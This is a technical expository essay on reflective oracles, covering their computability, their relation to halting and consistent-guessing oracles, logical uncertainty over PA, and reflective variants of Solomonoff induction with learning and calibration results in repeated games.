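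The B auxiliary players ensure that each copy chooses 1 with the same probability as its main player. Each copy plays against one auxiliary player. The copy gets 1 if it matches the auxiliary player, and the auxiliary player gets 1 if it matches the main player while the copy matches neither. Suppose the main player chooses 1 with probability q and the copy does so with probability r. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is r(1 − q) from choosing 0 and q(1 − r) from choosing 1. If r were above q, the auxiliary player would always choose 0, the copy would do the same, and r would be 0. If r were below q, the auxiliary player would always choose 1, the copy would do the same, and r would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so r = q.

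For example, take the liar that queries the oracle about itself twice at threshold 0.5 and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. Here n = 1 and B = 2, so the game has five players: one main player, two copies and two auxiliary players. The main player gets 0.5 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 0 if both copies choose 1 and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − x² if everyone chooses 1 with probability x. The two payoffs must be equal, so x ≈ 0.707, as before.

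These oracles correspond to equilibria of finite games, which Nash's theorem guarantees exist, so any algorithm that finds equilibria will find the oracles. But the games get large, and a game for a hundred queries about machines that make up to ten calls each needs 2,100 players. The method also requires a finite set of queries and a known limit on the number of calls, so it can't produce an oracle for all machines.

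### Approximating an oracle for all machines

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is nevertheless limit-computable. Their program lists all possible queries and searches through partial oracles in stages. A partial oracle at stage k assigns each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. Stage k therefore has (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ possible partial oracles, which is 729 at stage 3 and about 10³⁰ at stage 10.

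To test a partial oracle, the program runs the machines in the first k queries for at most k steps each. When a machine makes one of those k queries, the program returns each answer with slightly less than the probability the partial oracle assigns to it, and abandons the run with the remaining probability. It also abandons any run that makes a query outside the first k. The program therefore underestimates the output probabilities. If its estimate for output 1 is above the query's threshold p, the partial oracle must answer 1 with certainty, and if its estimate for output 0 is above 1 − p, the partial oracle must answer 0 with certainty. The program rejects any partial oracle that breaks either rule.

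For instance, suppose k is large enough for the liar to finish, and a partial oracle answers 1 to the liar's query with probability 0.75. The liar then outputs 0 with probability slightly below 0.75. Since this is above 0.5, the partial oracle should have answered 0 with certainty, so the program rejects it.

When a partial oracle passes, the program looks for one at the next stage that also passes and differs from it by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ on each of the first k queries. If there isn't one, it goes back and tries another. The search still depends on the fixed-point proof, which guarantees that a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's probabilities gives a partial oracle that passes at every stage, so the program never runs out of candidates. Each stage has only finitely many partial oracles, so the program revises its choice at each stage only finitely often. The partial oracles it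 settles on converge to an oracle. If a machine outputs 1 with probability above p under that oracle, the underestimates eventually exceed p, and from then on the tests force the answer 1. The limit is therefore reflective.

Wyeth and colleagues extended the search to step oracles with any finite number of output symbols, adding tests to ensure that each symbol has a single cut-off and that the cut-offs add up to 1. For a given machine, input and symbol, the answers must not rise as the threshold rises, and the partial oracle may randomise at no more than one threshold. The lowest thresholds with the answer 0, one for each symbol, must add up to at least 1, and the highest thresholds with the answer 1 must add up to at most 1. Wyeth and colleagues also reduced the answer probabilities by 1/2ᵏ, twice as much as in the original search, so that the underestimates never fall from one stage to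 the next, as they could with the smaller reduction.

The result covers only some reflective oracles, because others let a machine compute distributions that are not limit-computable. Every distribution that an ordinary program can compute to any desired accuracy is available with every reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues don't know whether any others are.

### Why no program can compute one

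Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that some reflective oracle answers 1 to any given query. We could then write a machine T that calculates this probability for the query about T itself at threshold 1/2. T outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

T works like the program Q in the argument against computable coherent probabilities. T never tosses a coin or consults the oracle, and it always halts, so the oracle must answer the query about T with certainty. A calculation accurate to within 1/3 shows which answer that is, and T does the opposite. So no program can calculate the oracle's answers this accurately.

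The liar avoids this contradiction because it has to query the oracle, which can answer at random. T would have access to the probabilities of those answers without sampling them.

Leike and colleagues use the same machine to show that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. Suppose a machine H could use any reflective oracle to determine whether a program halts, and was right more than half the time on every program. We give H the limit-computable oracle. A query about H at threshold 1/2 then has a definite answer, so a machine with this oracle can decide the halting problem without error. But by the limit lemma, such a machine can also calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to any accuracy, so it can do what T does, which is impossible.

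This rules out a method that works with every reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles still have that power. For a machine that runs forever on every input, the cut-offs can take any value, so some reflective oracle has a cut-off of 1 for the input n if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. One query to that oracle at threshold 1/2 then shows whether the nth program halts. By the argument above, such an oracle can't be limit-computable.

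A commenter on *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* points out that some reflective oracles are low, which means that an ordinary halting oracle can determine whether any machine that uses the reflective oracle halts. A halting oracle can't do this for machines that use a halting oracle, so a low oracle is strictly weaker than a halting oracle. This follows from the low basis theorem, which applies to searches like the one above, where a program can eventually reject every wrong option but can never confirm a right one.

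### Guesses that converge without a signal

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because a limit-computable ideal has an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time to get a provisional answer. Reflective oracles can be limit-computable, and so can strategies that use them. Leike and colleagues show that in any computable game between several players who know the game and one another's strategies, there are limit-computable strategies that are each optimal given the others.

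A provisional answer can still be badly wrong, and so can others that depend on it. If a machine runs a long calculation and then outputs 1, the search might answer 0 to a query about it at threshold 1/2 until the calculation finishes. The search then has to change that answer, along with its answers about any machines that depend on it. As with guesses about halting, nothing indicates when the search has made its last change. No program can even calculate a long enough running time, because we could then run the search for that long and read off the oracle's answers, which no program can compute.

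So limit-computability may not be the most important boundary. A quantity one level further up the hierarchy also has an approximating program, but that program needs two large enough numbers, and how large the second must be depends on the first. Someone who can't tell when one number is large enough isn't much worse off with two. The difference between computable and limit-computable matters more, because a program for a computable quantity stops once it reaches the requested accuracy.

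### Oracles for machines with short running times

One way to get a computable oracle is to require correct answers only about machines with short running times. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why the obvious version fails. If each query includes a number n, the oracle could be required to be right about any machine that finishes within some polynomial in n steps. To learn the output of a long calculation, we can then write a machine that simulates it for n steps and, if the calculation hasn't finished, queries the oracle about the same machine with 2ⁿ in place of n. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n steps, so every machine in this chain stays within its own limit. Starting from n = 10, the second machine simulates 1,024 steps and the third simulates 2¹⁰²⁴. The oracle would therefore have to give the correct output of every calculation that eventually halts.

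To stop the limit from growing, every machine in the chain must keep both its running time and the length of its queries below the same bound f(n), which is fixed once the first machine has its n. The oracle may answer anything about a machine that breaks this rule. Only finitely many queries are short enough to matter, so a program can compute suitable answers.

These oracles are still powerful. The post argues that, up to a constant factor in the bound, a machine with one can solve any problem that an ordinary machine can solve using f(n) cells of memory, even if the ordinary machine would need far more than f(n) steps. The machine does a few steps and passes the intermediate result to the next machine inside a query. The oracle can also find out whether a puzzle has a solution. *Bounded Oracle Induction* gives the example of a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. A machine that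 picks the variables' values at random satisfies the formula with probability at least 1/2ⁿ if the formula can be satisfied, and with probability 0 otherwise, so a single query at threshold 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ tells the two cases apart.

A commenter on *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* found the proof of the memory result unclear and the existence proof not yet rigorous, but expected the existence proof to work. The games with main, copy and auxiliary players should supply that proof, since the numbers of queries and calls are both limited. The commenter also asked for an upper limit on what these oracles can do, which the post doesn't give.

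It also doesn't give the time needed to compute the oracle, which must be at least the time that the hardest of those puzzles requires. The game method would be impractical even for tiny bounds. There are about two million queries of up to 20 bits, and if each machine can make up to 20 calls, the game has about 86 million players. Useful bounds are much larger. *Bounded Oracle Induction* uses such an oracle to build a variant of the logical inductor. On day t, if the traders may run for f steps and the process considers l bits, the oracle has to cover running times that grow in proportion to l³ + t³l² + lf + f log f. With t = 100 and both l and f at 1,000, this comes to about 10¹² steps, up to a constant factor. These are the running times of the machines that the oracle answers queries about, and computing its answers would take far longer.

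## Does a reflective oracle do more for logical uncertainty than a halting oracle?

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano designed reflective oracles for agents that predict one another, and it isn't obvious that these oracles also help an agent reason about mathematics. In February 2015, Taylor posted some ideas about making decisions with a reflective oracle. A commenter suggested that an algorithm could use the oracle to reason about itself, starting from axioms describing the oracle's behavior. The algorithm would treat its own output as a mathematical fact it was unsure of, and could choose an action by conditioning on such facts. But the commenter did not know whether this would add anything to logical uncertainty with a halting oracle.

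A reflective oracle adds nothing to a halting oracle for reasoning about sentences of arithmetic, and an agent that replaced its halting oracle with a reflective one could do worse on them. Any gain must come from what the agent can believe about machines that use the same reflective oracle it does.

### Putting a sentence to the oracle

To ask about a sentence φ, the agent describes a machine that searches all proofs from PA's axioms. The machine outputs 1 if it finds a proof of φ and 0 if it finds a proof of ¬φ. The agent queries the oracle about this machine at threshold 1/2. If PA proves φ, the machine is certain to output 1, so the oracle must answer 1. If PA refutes φ, the oracle must answer 0. If φ is independent of PA, the machine runs forever and the oracle may give either answer.

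One query therefore settles the parity of the googolth digit of pi, as it did with a halting oracle. The twin prime claim is different, because PA might prove it, refute it or leave it undecided. A halting oracle can show which. With a reflective oracle, an answer of 1 shows only that PA does not refute the claim.

Queries at other thresholds sometimes reveal more. Suppose the oracle has a single cut-off for each machine, as in the definition Wyeth and colleagues use, and this machine's cut-off is 0.37. The oracle answers 1 at threshold 0.3, which rules out that PA refutes φ, and 0 at threshold 0.4, which rules out that PA proves φ, so the agent can conclude that φ is independent. But the cut-off for an independent sentence may also be exactly 0 or 1, and then no query distinguishes the sentence from one that PA decides.

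The cut-off of 0.37 is not a degree of belief in φ, because it has nothing to do with how plausible φ is. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle can complete two machines differently even when their output probabilities are the same. Rewriting the proof search without changing what it finds could therefore move the cut-off from 0.37 to 0.92. The cut-offs for different sentences can also violate the laws of probability. C₂, the sentence "PA together with C₁ is consistent", implies C₁, which is "PA is consistent", so C₂ cannot be more probable than C₁. Yet the cut-off could be 0.9 for C₂ and 0.2 for C₁.

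For a claim that some program never halts, such as C₁, any cut-off above 0 proves the claim, and a cut-off of 0.2 proves it as well as 0.9 does. If the program did halt, PA would refute the claim and the cut-off would be 0. The agent learns nothing from a cut-off of 0, because the claim may be false, or it may be true and unprovable.

An oracle might represent ignorance by giving every machine that runs forever a cut-off of 1/2. Some reflective oracles do this for all such machines that never consult the oracle, which makes them as powerful as a halting oracle. A machine that runs an ordinary program and then outputs 1 would have a cut-off of 1 if the program halts and 1/2 if it doesn't, so one query at threshold 3/4 would determine whether the program halts.

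Any other rule that a program can apply has the same effect. We can write a machine that computes the cut-off the rule would give it if it ran forever, then runs the program in question. If the program stops, the machine outputs 1 if that cut-off was at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. We can then tell from the machine's actual cut-off whether the program stopped. So if a reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle, no program can predict how it treats the machines that never halt. The commenter also wondered whether the oracle's behaviour might suggest a better definition of idealised mathematical intuition, but it offers no usable pattern for sentences that PA leaves open.

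### A complete extension without a halting oracle

Separate queries about independent sentences can contradict one another because each proof search starts from PA alone. The agent can avoid this by making each search start from everything it has accepted so far. As in the coin-tossing construction, it lists all the sentences as φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and starts with T₀ as the axioms of PA. At step n:

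1. Describe a machine that searches for a contradiction in Tₙ₋₁ together with φₙ and, in parallel, for one in Tₙ₋₁ together with ¬φₙ.
2. Have the machine output 0 if it finds that φₙ leads to a contradiction, and 1 if it finds that ¬φₙ does.
3. Query the machine at threshold 1/2. Add φₙ on an answer of 1 and ¬φₙ on an answer of 0.

If Tₙ₋₁ is consistent, at most one of the two searches can succeed. If φₙ contradicts Tₙ₋₁, the machine is certain to output 0, so the oracle must answer 0 and the agent rejects φₙ. If ¬φₙ contradicts Tₙ₋₁, the oracle must answer 1 and the agent accepts φₙ. If neither does, the machine runs forever, but the agent can then accept or reject φₙ without contradiction. So each step preserves consistency, and the agent builds a complete extension of PA. The agent has to record each answer, because the oracle might answer differently if asked again.

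The construction needs very little from the oracle. The machines halt whenever the answer matters, so the main definition in *Reflective Oracles* is enough, even though it doesn't constrain the oracle's answers about machines that don't halt. The machines also never query the oracle.

The agent never finds out which of the oracle's answers were free choices. Suppose the oracle answers 0 about C₁. The agent then accepts the false statement "PA is inconsistent", but no search will ever derive a contradiction from it. A coin-tossing agent with a halting oracle can end up with the same false theory, but it can also ask the oracle directly whether a search for a contradiction in PA halts.

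With a fixed threshold of 1/2, nearly every sentence gets probability 0 or 1, because the oracle's answer is random only when a cut-off is exactly 1/2. To get other probabilities, the agent can draw a random number r between 0 and 1 at each step and accept φₙ if r is below the machine's cut-off. The binary search that lets a machine sample from a completed distribution makes this comparison in finite time, with probability 1. If the cut-off for C₁ is 0.7, the agent accepts C₁ with probability 0.7. The agent must reject C₂ whenever it has rejected C₁, so if the cut-off for C₂ is 0.2 once the agent has accepted C₁, C₂ has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

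When PA and the earlier choices force an answer, the cut-off is 0 or 1, and r falls on the correct side with probability 1. A run therefore gives a complete extension with probability 1, and the probabilities are coherent. The agent can find the probability of φₙ by describing a machine that runs the construction as far as φₙ and outputs 1 if it accepts φₙ. This machine does use the oracle, and its cut-off is that probability.

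But these coherent probabilities still rest on arbitrary cut-offs. With a different reflective oracle, C₁ might have probability 0.05, or 0.

### The consistent guessing problem

The fixed-threshold construction needs only a device that reports the output of any program that halts with 0 or 1, and gives some answer for every other program. Scott Aaronson named this task the consistent guessing problem in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. Gödel's original proof that PA is incomplete assumed somewhat more than PA's consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser later showed that consistency is enough. Aaronson wanted to derive Rosser's stronger theorem from facts about computer programs, and later learned that a 1967 textbook by Stephen Kleene has essentially the same argument.

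The proof first shows that no program can solve the consistent guessing problem, because another program could run any proposed solver on its own source code and output the opposite of the solver's guess.

Suppose some consistent theory that includes PA decides every sentence, and a program can list its axioms. To guess the output of a program R, we search the theory's proofs until we find one of "R outputs 1" or one of "R does not output 1". We guess 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The search always ends because the theory decides every sentence. If R outputs 1 or 0, the theory proves the true sentence of the two and, because it is consistent, does not prove the other, so our guess is correct. This would be a program for consistent guessing. Since there is no such program, there is no such theory.

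The second half of the proof also works if the complete extension comes from an oracle, since we can look up "R outputs 1" in it and guess accordingly. The construction in the last section turns guesses into a complete extension, so the two problems are equivalent. Logicians say that an oracle has PA degree if a machine can use it to compute a complete extension of PA. The same oracles give complete extensions not only of PA but of ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, and of any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. A comment on Taylor's *dequantifying first order theories* adds that they can compute a model of the theory.

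Taylor concluded in that post that PA's statements may seem to refer to high levels of the hierarchy of oracles, but for proof theory they might as well refer to a consistent guessing oracle, which is at a low level. The commenter disagreed. Taylor's reading seems right for provability and consistency, since one low-level oracle can give consistent answers about sentences of any complexity, including those with the form of the twin prime claim. But consistent answers can still be false, as when a complete extension of PA contains "PA is inconsistent".

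A reflective oracle can be used as a consistent guessing oracle by querying each program at threshold 1/2. More surprisingly, a consistent guessing oracle can be used to compute the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle to any accuracy. In the search that Leike and colleagues use to approximate a reflective oracle, an ordinary program can eventually detect that a partial oracle can't be extended forever, but it can't confirm that one can. Given two partial oracles, we can describe a program that waits for one of them to fail and then outputs the other. A consistent guess about this program's output picks the one that can be extended if only one fails, and either choice works if neither fails. This comparison is repeated at each stage of the search, with a knockout tournament when there are more than two candidates.

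So a consistent guessing oracle can give an agent that cares only about arithmetic anything a reflective oracle is guaranteed to give it.

### Why guessing is easier than halting

A machine with a halting oracle can solve the consistent guessing problem. It asks the oracle whether the program halts. If so, it runs the program and returns the output, and otherwise it guesses 0. An oracle for consistent guessing is not always enough to solve the halting problem. This follows from the low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972. *Limit complexities revisited* (2008) gives a short proof of the theorem, which applies to consistent guessing as follows.

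Consider all the complete lists of answers that a consistent guessing oracle could give. A program can recognise a wrong list eventually, when some program halts with an output that differs from the list, but it can never confirm a right one. Now go through the machines that consult such a list, one at a time:

1. Ask whether the machine halts with every list that remains. If it does, there is some finite time by which it has halted with every list not yet known to be wrong. An ordinary program can search for such a time, so a halting oracle can answer the question.
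2. If the machine halts with every remaining list, keep them all. If not, keep only the lists with which it runs forever.
3. Go on to the next machine.

At least one list survives all the steps. A halting oracle can repeat the steps up to any given machine to determine whether that machine halts when it has access to this list, so the list is low.

Consistent guessing is strictly easier than the halting problem, because such a list, like a low reflective oracle, is strictly weaker than a halting oracle. No program can solve either problem.

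Deciding which sentences PA proves is exactly as hard as the halting problem, so an agent needs less computational power to consistently judge every sentence true or false than to know which of those judgments follow from PA.

### Keeping every possibility open

The coin-tossing agent gives every sentence a probability above 0 unless PA refutes it. An agent with a reflective oracle can't safely do the same by tossing its own coins for independent sentences, because it can't reliably tell which sentences are independent. If it tossed a coin for a refutable sentence, it might accept a contradiction.

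No cleverer method would work with every reflective oracle. Suppose a machine could use any such oracle to estimate, to any accuracy, coherent probabilities over PA that are 0 only for refutable sentences. To find out whether PA refutes φ, the machine could alternate between searching for a refutation and improving its estimate of φ's probability. If PA refutes φ, the search eventually succeeds. Otherwise, φ's probability is above 0, and some estimate is eventually accurate enough to show this. The machine could therefore decide what PA refutes, and so what PA proves. This would let it solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle, which Leike and colleagues proved impossible.

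Drawing complete extensions at random in some other way doesn't help, because the agent could query the reflective oracle to estimate the probabilities the procedure produces.

An agent that uses a low reflective oracle and has coherent beliefs over PA must therefore give probability 0 to some sentence that PA does not refute. The same argument shows that the coin-tossing construction needs the full power of its halting oracle, since anyone who could estimate its probabilities could solve the halting problem.

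### Machines that use the same oracle

The table compares what an agent can count on with each device. Some reflective oracles are at least as powerful as a halting oracle, so the comparison uses only what an agent can do with every reflective oracle.

| | Halting oracle | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an ordinary program halts | always correct | no reliable method |
| Coherent probabilities over PA | yes, using coin tosses | yes, using random thresholds |
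| Probability above 0 for every independent sentence | yes | not guaranteed |
| Predicting machines that use the same oracle | no general method | yes, if they halt with probability 1 |
| Computability | limit-computable | never computable, sometimes limit-computable |

The reflective oracle does better only at predicting machines that use the same oracle. An agent with a halting oracle can predict a machine that shares its oracle by running that machine, as long as it halts. But two agents that try to predict each other this way never finish.

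An agent with a halting oracle can still predict agents that use a weaker device, such as a limit-computable reflective oracle. It can calculate that oracle's answer probabilities, and so the behaviour of any agent that uses the oracle and always reaches a decision. But it has no way to treat agents with its own powers as equals.

The commenter proposed reasoning from axioms about the oracle. We can add to PA a symbol for the oracle's answer probabilities, along with axioms stating the reflective conditions. A program can list these axioms, so a halting oracle can draw a complete extension of the larger theory at random, just as it did for PA. A reflective oracle can build one too. The theory proves that the liar outputs 1 with probability 1/2, but it does not determine the probability for the machine that repeats the oracle's answer about itself.

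Neither case is logical uncertainty. An agent that is unsure what the liar will output is unsure about the result of a random process, and more computation would not help. If the agent is unsure what the machine that repeats the oracle's answer will output, it doesn't know which of many possible reflective oracles it has, and it can find out by querying the oracle at thresholds 1/4 and 3/4.

The commenter's doubt is therefore justified about computing beliefs, because a halting oracle can also produce coherent beliefs from the new axioms. But the machines those axioms describe include an agent that uses the reflective oracle and not one that uses a halting oracle to compute its beliefs. For the agent with the reflective oracle, the axioms apply to its own behaviour and to that of the agents it deals with.

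## Can a predictor with a reflective oracle learn, and are its probabilities calibrated?

A reflective oracle lets an agent predict any machine that uses the same oracle and always halts, as long as the agent has that machine's program. Usually the agent has only a record of the machine's past behavior and has to learn from that.

The standard idealisation of this kind of learning is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It predicts an endless sequence of bits, one at a time. Its hypotheses are programs that output bits. A program with a description K bits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), so simpler hypotheses count for more. Conditioning on the observed bits then moves weight towards the programs that gave those bits high probability.

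### The best predictor is missing from its own class

Suppose some program P predicted every sequence about as well as any other program could. We could then write a program that runs P and always outputs the bit to which P assigns the lower probability. P gives each of these bits a probability of at most 1/2, while a predictor that computes the same sequence gives each one probability 1. The gap between their total scores grows with every bit, so no program can predict every sequence about as well as all other programs.

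A halting oracle makes Solomonoff induction possible, because it shows which hypotheses will never produce their next bit. But machines that use a halting oracle can then use the same trick against the predictor. Kusum notes that the problem recurs with every deterministic oracle. The problem matters whenever the world contains other predictors. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that chooses actions using Solomonoff induction. AIXI cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI.

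In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) considered repairing this with a consistent guessing oracle that also covers the machines that use it. The usual diagonal argument rules out such an oracle, so they used a reflective oracle instead.

Each hypothesis is now a machine that takes the bits so far and outputs the next one. The oracle completes any machine that might run forever, so every hypothesis gives proper probabilities. To predict the next bit, the predictor does the following:

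1. Draw a machine at random, with simpler machines more likely, and complete it.
2. Keep it with the probability that it would have produced the bits seen so far. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
3. Run the completed machine on those bits and output the result.

For example, suppose the only hypotheses are "always 1" with weight 1/4 and a fair coin with weight 3/4, and the bits so far are 111. The predictor keeps "always 1" every time it draws it, but keeps the coin only one time in eight. Their weights therefore end up in the ratio 8 to 3, and the predictor outputs 1 with probability 8/11 + 3/22, or about 0.86.

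The procedure halts with probability 1 and uses only coin tosses and the oracle, so it is one of the machines in its own hypothesis class.

### Dominance

Write ξ for the predictor, ν for any hypothesis in its class, and K(ν) for the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. For every finite string of bits x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

This property, called dominance, limits how far the predictor can fall behind ν, measured by log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that came up loses log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of 1/2 means a loss of one bit and a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.15. The losses over a string x add up to log₂(1/ξ(x)). Taking logarithms in the inequality shows that ξ loses at most K(ν) bits more than ν does. If ν has a 100-bit description, ξ is at most 100 bits behind after a trillion predictions, whatever the sequence.

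Consider applying this to an environment that queries the oracle about ξ at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. If ξ gives 1 any probability other than exactly 1/2, the environment is certain to output the bit that ξ gives the lower probability. ξ's log loss on that round is then more than one bit, while the correct hypothesis has no loss. If the environment has a K-bit description, the expected number of such rounds is therefore at most K. From some point on, ξ's forecast is always exactly 1/2, and the oracle's answers make the environment's output random. Fallenstein and colleagues state the general theorem that the predictor converges to the true probabilities in any environment that a machine with the oracle can compute.

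The sampling procedure needs weights that a machine can calculate and that add up to 1. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) meet neither condition, since no program can compute the length of the shortest description of a hypothesis. A program can only approximate these weights from below. Wyeth and colleagues handle them with a machine Q that has access to its own text. Given the bits x, Q outputs a further bit b with probability

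Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(xb) / Q̄(x),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses and Q̄ is the completion of Q. Q finds Q̄(x) by binary search, with queries about its own behaviour on shorter strings, so it never has to run itself. Completion can only raise the probability of an output. Multiplying through by Q̄(x) therefore shows that Q̄(xb) is at least the weighted sum, which is dominance.

### Players who learn to predict one another

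In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by conditioning, and plays a best response. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give positive probability to what the others actually do.

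The condition is hard to meet with a large class of strategies, because a best response to beliefs about a class tends to fall outside the class. One small class that meets it contains the strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, makes the class fail the condition. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that meets it.

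The strategies that machines with a given reflective oracle can compute are such a class. It includes every computable strategy, a dominant mixture of all its members, and a best response to that mixture. Machines can compute the best response because later rewards count for less, which lets them calculate the long-run value of each action to any accuracy, and the oracle compares two actions as it did for one-shot games. Each player can therefore believe that the others follow the mixture, and play a best response to it. Since these best responses are also in the class, each player's belief gives the others' real strategies positive probability.

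Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule this out, but the new class violates an assumption of John Nachbar's theorem. The assumption is, roughly, that for every randomised strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class always takes actions to which the randomised strategy gives a reasonable probability. The new class contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the t-th machine's move and does the opposite. Any deterministic machine is the t-th for some t, and in that round it makes a move to which this strategy gives probability zero.

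Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a theorem about games in which each payoff includes a small random real number. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players don't randomise, and in Matching Pennies they cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class excludes arbitrary real payoffs. They add that the oracle's choices about machines that never halt influence the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal.

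How much the players learn depends on whether they know the game. Suppose each player in a computable repeated game sees every move and knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily the others'. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, for any ε above 0, play almost surely comes to resemble an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In Matching Pennies, for example, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. Leike and colleagues suggested this convergence result in 2016 without proving it, and wrongly required players to know that the others are Bayesian too.

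Players who don't know what game they are playing can fail to learn to play well even if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the truth some weight. Leike and colleagues describe two such players in repeated Matching Pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the other always plays heads and wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its play if the other kept to its routine. But each has a prior that gives high probability to earning nothing ever again if the player departs from its routine, so neither departs from it or learns what would happen.

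Thompson sampling avoids this trap by making the player explore. The player draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If all players use Thompson sampling, then for any ε above 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response approaches 1, even if the players begin unaware of one another. Some limit-computable strategies achieve this, though these strategies may still respond badly in situations that never come up.

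### Rules that cover only some of the bits

These convergence results assume that some machine in the class generates the whole sequence, an assumption Kusum drops. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits come from a source that no program can compute. A good predictor should still learn to predict the even-numbered bits by copying, even though it has no correct hypothesis about the whole sequence.

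Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn a rule that determines only some of the bits in a sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 how to use the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that it repeatedly becomes uncertain about even bits that the rule determines. They also proved that a version with its probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 does learn such rules. They left open whether this version learns rules that only assign probabilities to bits.

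Kusum's proof for the reflective predictor ξ compares it with a hypothesis that copies ξ's own forecast for each odd bit and gives probability 1 to a repeat at each even position. A machine with the oracle can compute ξ's forecasts, and therefore this hypothesis, so ξ dominates it. Let C be the resulting limit, in bits, on how much ξ's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's. Both have the same loss on odd bits, and the hypothesis has no loss on even bits, so ξ's total loss on even bits is at most C. If C is 50, ξ can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 50 times, and 0.9 or less at most 328 times. This holds for every sequence that obeys the rule.

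The argument depends on ξ belonging to its own class. The forecasts of ordinary Solomonoff induction are only limit-computable, so a hypothesis that copies them may be outside the class that Solomonoff induction dominates.

The same method works for rules that give a range of probabilities. A rule might state that after two 1s in a row, the chance of another is between 0.6 and 0.8, and leave all other cases open. The comparison hypothesis moves ξ's forecast to the nearest permitted value, so it turns 0.9 into 0.8 and leaves 0.7 alone. Let dₜ be the distance from ξ's forecast for bit t to the permitted range, and K the length of the shortest description of the rule. For any source that obeys the rule, computable or not, Kusum proves that

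E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K + C)(ln 2)/2,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 3,466, over an infinite sequence. The bound doesn't limit how late they can come, and C depends on how we encode programs. Kusum extends the result to rules about the next m bits, with a bound roughly m times as large.

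### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happen. The statistician A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian predictor assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, but its probabilities might be wrong. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, including one that an opponent chooses to make its predictions fail.

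To check forecasts near 0.7, we give each forecast p a weight w between 0 and 1. The weight might be 1 in the middle of the range from 0.6 to 0.8 and fade to 0 at the edges. For a small number y, a comparison hypothesis then changes the probability of a 1 from p to

p(1 + yw(1 − p)).

With y = 0.1 and w = 1, the comparison hypothesis changes 0.7 to 0.721. If 1s came up more often than ξ predicted in this range, the comparison hypothesis would keep gaining on ξ, which is impossible because ξ dominates it. A negative y tests whether 1s come up less often than predicted. Let W be the total weight so far and A the most that either comparison hypothesis can gain, in natural-log units. The weighted average difference between outcomes and forecasts is at most A/(yW) + y in either direction. If A is 69 (about 100 bits) and y is 0.01, the difference is below 0.017 once W reaches a million. As W grows,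 we can take y as small as we like, so the difference converges to 0. If ξ makes too few forecasts in the range for W to grow without limit, the theorem gives no guarantee there.

Suppose an opponent outputs 0 whenever ξ's forecast for a 1 is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Forecasts that stayed above 0.6 would be followed only by 0s, which would violate calibration, so ξ's forecasts must approach 1/2. They might still be slightly above 1/2 infinitely often, and a 0 would follow each time. With a sharp cut-off at 1/2, this would count as a failure, so the weights have to fade gradually.

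Garrabrant and colleagues had proved a weaker result for logical inductors, which, unlike Kusum's predictor, need no oracle. The weighted average error of a logical inductor keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0, but it can drift away in between. They proved convergence only under an extra condition about feedback. Kusum's predictor receives each bit before it forecasts the next, so it can correct a bias immediately. A logical inductor may have to assign probabilities to thousands of similar sentences before anyone proves or refutes the first, and could make the same mistake about all of them.

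### An oracle that reports only forecasts

Kusum also shows that some dominant predictors encode their whole class, so anyone who could look up their forecasts could compute every hypothesis in it. One such predictor stores the other hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110 and so on. To store a probability p, it forecasts a 1 with probability 1/3 + p/3 after one of these strings. A sequence can begin with only one of them, so this changes at most one forecast on any sequence and lowers the probability of a string by at most a factor of 3.

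As an alternative to completion, Meulemans and colleagues propose an oracle that reports only the forecasts of their reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a weighted mixture of machines that can query the oracle about the mixture, for instance whether its probability of a 1 after a given string is above p. A fixed-point argument shows that such an oracle exists. The mixture's forecasts converge to the truth if one of these machines generates the sequence.

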